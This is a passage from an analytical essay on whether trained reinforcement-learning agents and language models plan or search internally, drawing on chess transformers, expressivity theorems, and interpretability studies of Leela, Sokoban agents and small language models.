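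SQIRL supports that premise for simple games, since its networks learned the values well enough to solve 69 of the 155 randomized BRIDGE tasks. Chess is a harder test because almost every game reaches new positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

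The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The next table compares it with other programs, using ratings from a separate tournament and the share of 10,000 puzzles solved. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search.

| Player | Search program used during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
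|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer, which has no search program, solves nearly as many puzzles as Stockfish, although its tournament rating is well below Stockfish's. Much of the search took place in advance, when Stockfish ran for the equivalent of 8,864 days to produce the training data.

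But the network might still search internally. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks of different depths but equal numbers of parameters. Those with 8 to 32 layers solved about 80 percent of the puzzles, compared with 55 percent for two layers and 41 percent for four. Ruoss and colleagues point out that additional layers may let a transformer carry out more steps of an iterative computation, as search requires. The argument holds only if the network computes the values without searching. The linear policies for simulated robots clearly don't search, but whether the chess network does is an open question.

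Acting greedily also requires values precise enough to distinguish between actions. In clearly winning positions, the transformer gave several moves the highest possible rating and sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

### Values that are hard to represent

A task can have simple rules but extremely complicated optimal values. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs one in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Both actions shift the digits one place to the left, and one of them also adds 1 at the nth digit, where n is the discount horizon. The reward is roughly the first digit, so the agent should create 1s that will later move to the front.

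For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces. The best policy, however, divides the states into 2^(n+1) intervals (2,048 when n = 10) and switches action between them. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the maximum needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with n, so a network with a fixed number of layers must become exponentially wide to represent one.

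Lookahead reduces this requirement. If the agent searches k steps ahead with the correct rules, it can play optimally with a value function of only 2^(n−k+1) pieces. Three steps of search reduce 2,048 pieces to 256.

Dong and colleagues also generated random tasks with simple rules. In one, the best policy had 765 pieces. DQN failed to find a nearly optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units, but adding three steps of lookahead to its Q-function produced one. They attribute the failure to the limits of what the network can represent. But a network of that size can represent a function with more than 16,000 pieces, so it was large enough to represent a good policy, and difficulty in training probably contributed.

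In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) proved a similar result for a broad class of tasks, using circuits of logic gates instead of neural networks. In their introductory example, the state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all the bits are zero. Small, shallow circuits can compute these rules. The optimal value is above zero only if the number of 1s is even, and a circuit of fixed depth needs exponentially many gates to check this.

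Neither result shows that a good policy must search. In the bit-flipping task, the agent can play perfectly by flipping two 1s while at least two remain, without checking whether the number of 1s is even. In the task with binary digits, the best action depends on a single digit, which a network with enough layers could extract by repeated doubling. These computations need several steps in sequence but do not involve comparing possible futures.

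Dong and colleagues also looked for this problem in realistic tasks, including robot control, but a large enough network matched the best known performance in every task they tried. Still, their theorem suggests that search is attractive when the rules are simple and the values are complicated.

### Lookahead depends on the judge

An agent with the optimal Q-function needs no lookahead in any task, including chess. The required depth therefore depends on how the agent evaluates the positions where its search stops, as well as on the task. One could object that a small k is then unremarkable, because a sufficiently good evaluation makes the required depth small in every task.

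The best reply is that k always relies on the same evaluation, the value of random play, which is very easy to obtain. Random play requires no training or knowledge of the task, and a network can learn its value without bootstrapping. When such a crude evaluation is good enough for a task, we learn something about the task.

Random play takes little compute, but estimating its values can be practically impossible, as in a long combination lock. The reply therefore works only for tasks where k and the number of rollouts are both small, meaning that H is small.

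If good values remove the need for lookahead, a task with a large k doesn't require internal search either, provided the network can learn good values some other way. DQN, which evaluates actions under a policy that keeps improving, solved more than half of the deterministic BRIDGE tasks with a k above 1. So a small k makes useful values easier to define and sometimes easier to learn, but a network may still be able to learn them when k is large.

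### Finding a policy and carrying it out

H measures how much experience GORP needs to find a policy, not what the policy computes afterwards. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a fixed list of actions is always enough in a deterministic task that always starts in the same state. All 155 original BRIDGE tasks are of this kind, so a policy for them never has to search, whatever the value of k. This is a serious objection to inferring little internal search from a small k, because the exact measurements of k come from these tasks.

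SQIRL is the best reply. Its tasks have random outcomes, so its finished policy usually has to react to what happens, but all the lookahead happens during training. When the policy acts, it only compares the predicted values of the available actions. Laidlaw and colleagues give a practical way to turn short lookahead into a policy with no explicit search. PPO and DQN may still find different policies for the same tasks.

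*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) examined the same division of labour in MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The paper reports that in most of the environments tested, search was most useful during training, where it supplied better targets for the policy to learn from and more informative data. Simple, shallow planning often worked as well as more complex planning. The paper also suggests that many popular environments may not fully test sophisticated reasoning, which limits how far the result extends to other tasks.

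A large H also does not imply internal search, because a policy that is hard to find can be easy to carry out. Random exploration practically never finds the code of a 100-step lock with ten actions, but storing the code takes only about 332 bits.

### New situations

Learned values may be wrong in situations unlike those in training, whereas a search can work out the consequences of each action in the new situation. SQIRL's guarantee assumes only that the network predicts well for the kinds of states in its training data. An agent that runs a company will meet situations that no training run contained. The 2019 argument that varied tasks favour internal search relies on the advantage that search has in such situations.

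However, search also depends on generalization. It needs a model that predicts what actions will do in the new situation and, unless it reaches the end of the task, a way to evaluate the states they lead to. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* reports that searching at test time improved performance in unfamiliar situations only slightly, and only when the model was highly accurate. In challenging environments, even a perfect simulator helped little without a good value function or policy to guide the search. The paper adds that if the value function and policy do generalize, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

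Learned values can also extend well beyond the training examples. Only 1.33 percent of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' chess puzzles were in the training data, so the transformer could not have solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles by memorization.

But chess also shows the limits of this reply. Adding 400 simulations per move raises Leela's rating by 440 points over its value network alone. Under the usual rating formula, the version with search would score about 93 percent of the points in a match between the two. Chess is the best case for search, because an agent knows the rules exactly and can predict the result of any sequence of moves. An agent that deals with customers and competitors has a much less reliable model. How much search would help such an agent in new situations depends on whether it can predict consequences better than it can learn to recognize good actions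 directly.

### What training favours

A policy may search even if it could perform well without searching. Training might select search because it is a compact way to encode a complicated policy, or because it earns slightly more reward. In the 100-step version of Freeway, for example, an agent needs deep lookahead only to guarantee a thirteenth crossing, but training rewards that crossing as much as any other.

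*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of learned planning in an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. Its recurrent network performs three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

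Together, these predictions form a plan that changes as the network computes. The plan grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several parts at a time. In one example, it first contains an attractive route, which the network replaces with a longer one when the first proves to be blocked. Bush and colleagues could steer the agent's behaviour by altering the internal plan. The plans emerged in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before a move.

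If solving the level earned the only reward, this would be a task with a k of 1 in which training nevertheless produces planning.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found something similar in Leela's policy network, which they ran without tree search. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from a slightly different input. If the output changes a lot, the network was using information stored in that part.

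"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" examines 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. The square where Leela's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was often crucial. Patching the activity for that square in one layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent would. Patching squares with no special role in the puzzle had a much smaller effect, even for the most influential of them. A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

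These figures come from positions chosen because lookahead was likely to matter, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their evidence covers one good line of play, so it does not show that the network compares many lines, as a tree search does. Leela's training also encouraged lookahead indirectly, because its policy network learned to predict which moves an external tree search would prefer.

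One can reply that short-sighted moves are unusually harmful in chess and Sokoban, so even a little lookahead raises the reward. A robot that walks with a fixed rhythm gains nothing from comparing future strides, so a search procedure would use part of its network for no benefit. This suggests that internal search is less likely in easy tasks with a small H, but that has not been established. Testing this claim would require looking for search inside networks trained on many tasks, with both small and large H.

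### Measuring a trained model directly

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to look for signs of planning in a trained model instead of inferring them from the task. The researchers trained small language models on two artificial tasks. In the first, a model continued a sequence according to the rules of an invented grammar. Complete sequences were 16 to 67 tokens long. In the second, it read a shuffled list of links between points and wrote a path of four or six points from the start to the goal.

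They compressed the model's internal activity while it read the prompt into a single code, and its final internal state before each output token into another. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes, a and b:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b)/(p(a) p(b))],

where the sum covers all pairs of codes and p is how often each code or pair occurs. The result is zero if the codes are unrelated. It is 1 bit if there are two equally common codes and each always occurs with the same partner.

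In the grammar task, the shared information was highest for the first output token and fell to about a fifth of that by the tenth. In path-finding, it stayed high along the path. For four-point paths, activity during the prompt shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with that of the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

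They also tested whether the model represents a correct path that it does not choose. Each problem had two correct paths and one decoy. In models trained in the usual way, activity during the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy when paths had four points, but only 1.45 times as much when they had six. The models also solved fewer of the problems with longer paths, 60 percent compared with 92 percent for the shorter ones.

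The shorter outputs showed stronger signs of planning, which is further evidence that a task's length is a poor guide to how much planning it involves. But mutual information does not measure planning directly, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it only to compare trends within a task. In the grammar task, many continuations are valid, so later tokens can depend on choices the model has not yet made, and the shared information could fall with distance even if the model plans. In path-finding, the prompt leaves only two correct answers, so shared information with later points is less surprising.

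Predictability causes a similar difficulty in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), which studied models that write out their reasoning. The researchers used a probe to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal state. For each of the next two tokens, the probe's five guesses included the correct one more than half the time. Its predictions reached further only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, which a probe can predict even if the model is not comparing alternatives. A model that reasons in writing can also compare plans in the text itself, and a test of its internal foresight would miss those comparisons.

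Tests that intervene in the network give stronger evidence. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that a probe can find from information that affects the output when researchers change it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and shapes the text before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ability to plan increased with size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

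Finding lookahead inside a network is not enough to predict how the network will act. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output did not. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed lookahead working normally in these positions. The later layers shifted the output toward safer moves, often in place of a winning sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened this effect, the network found the correct move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.
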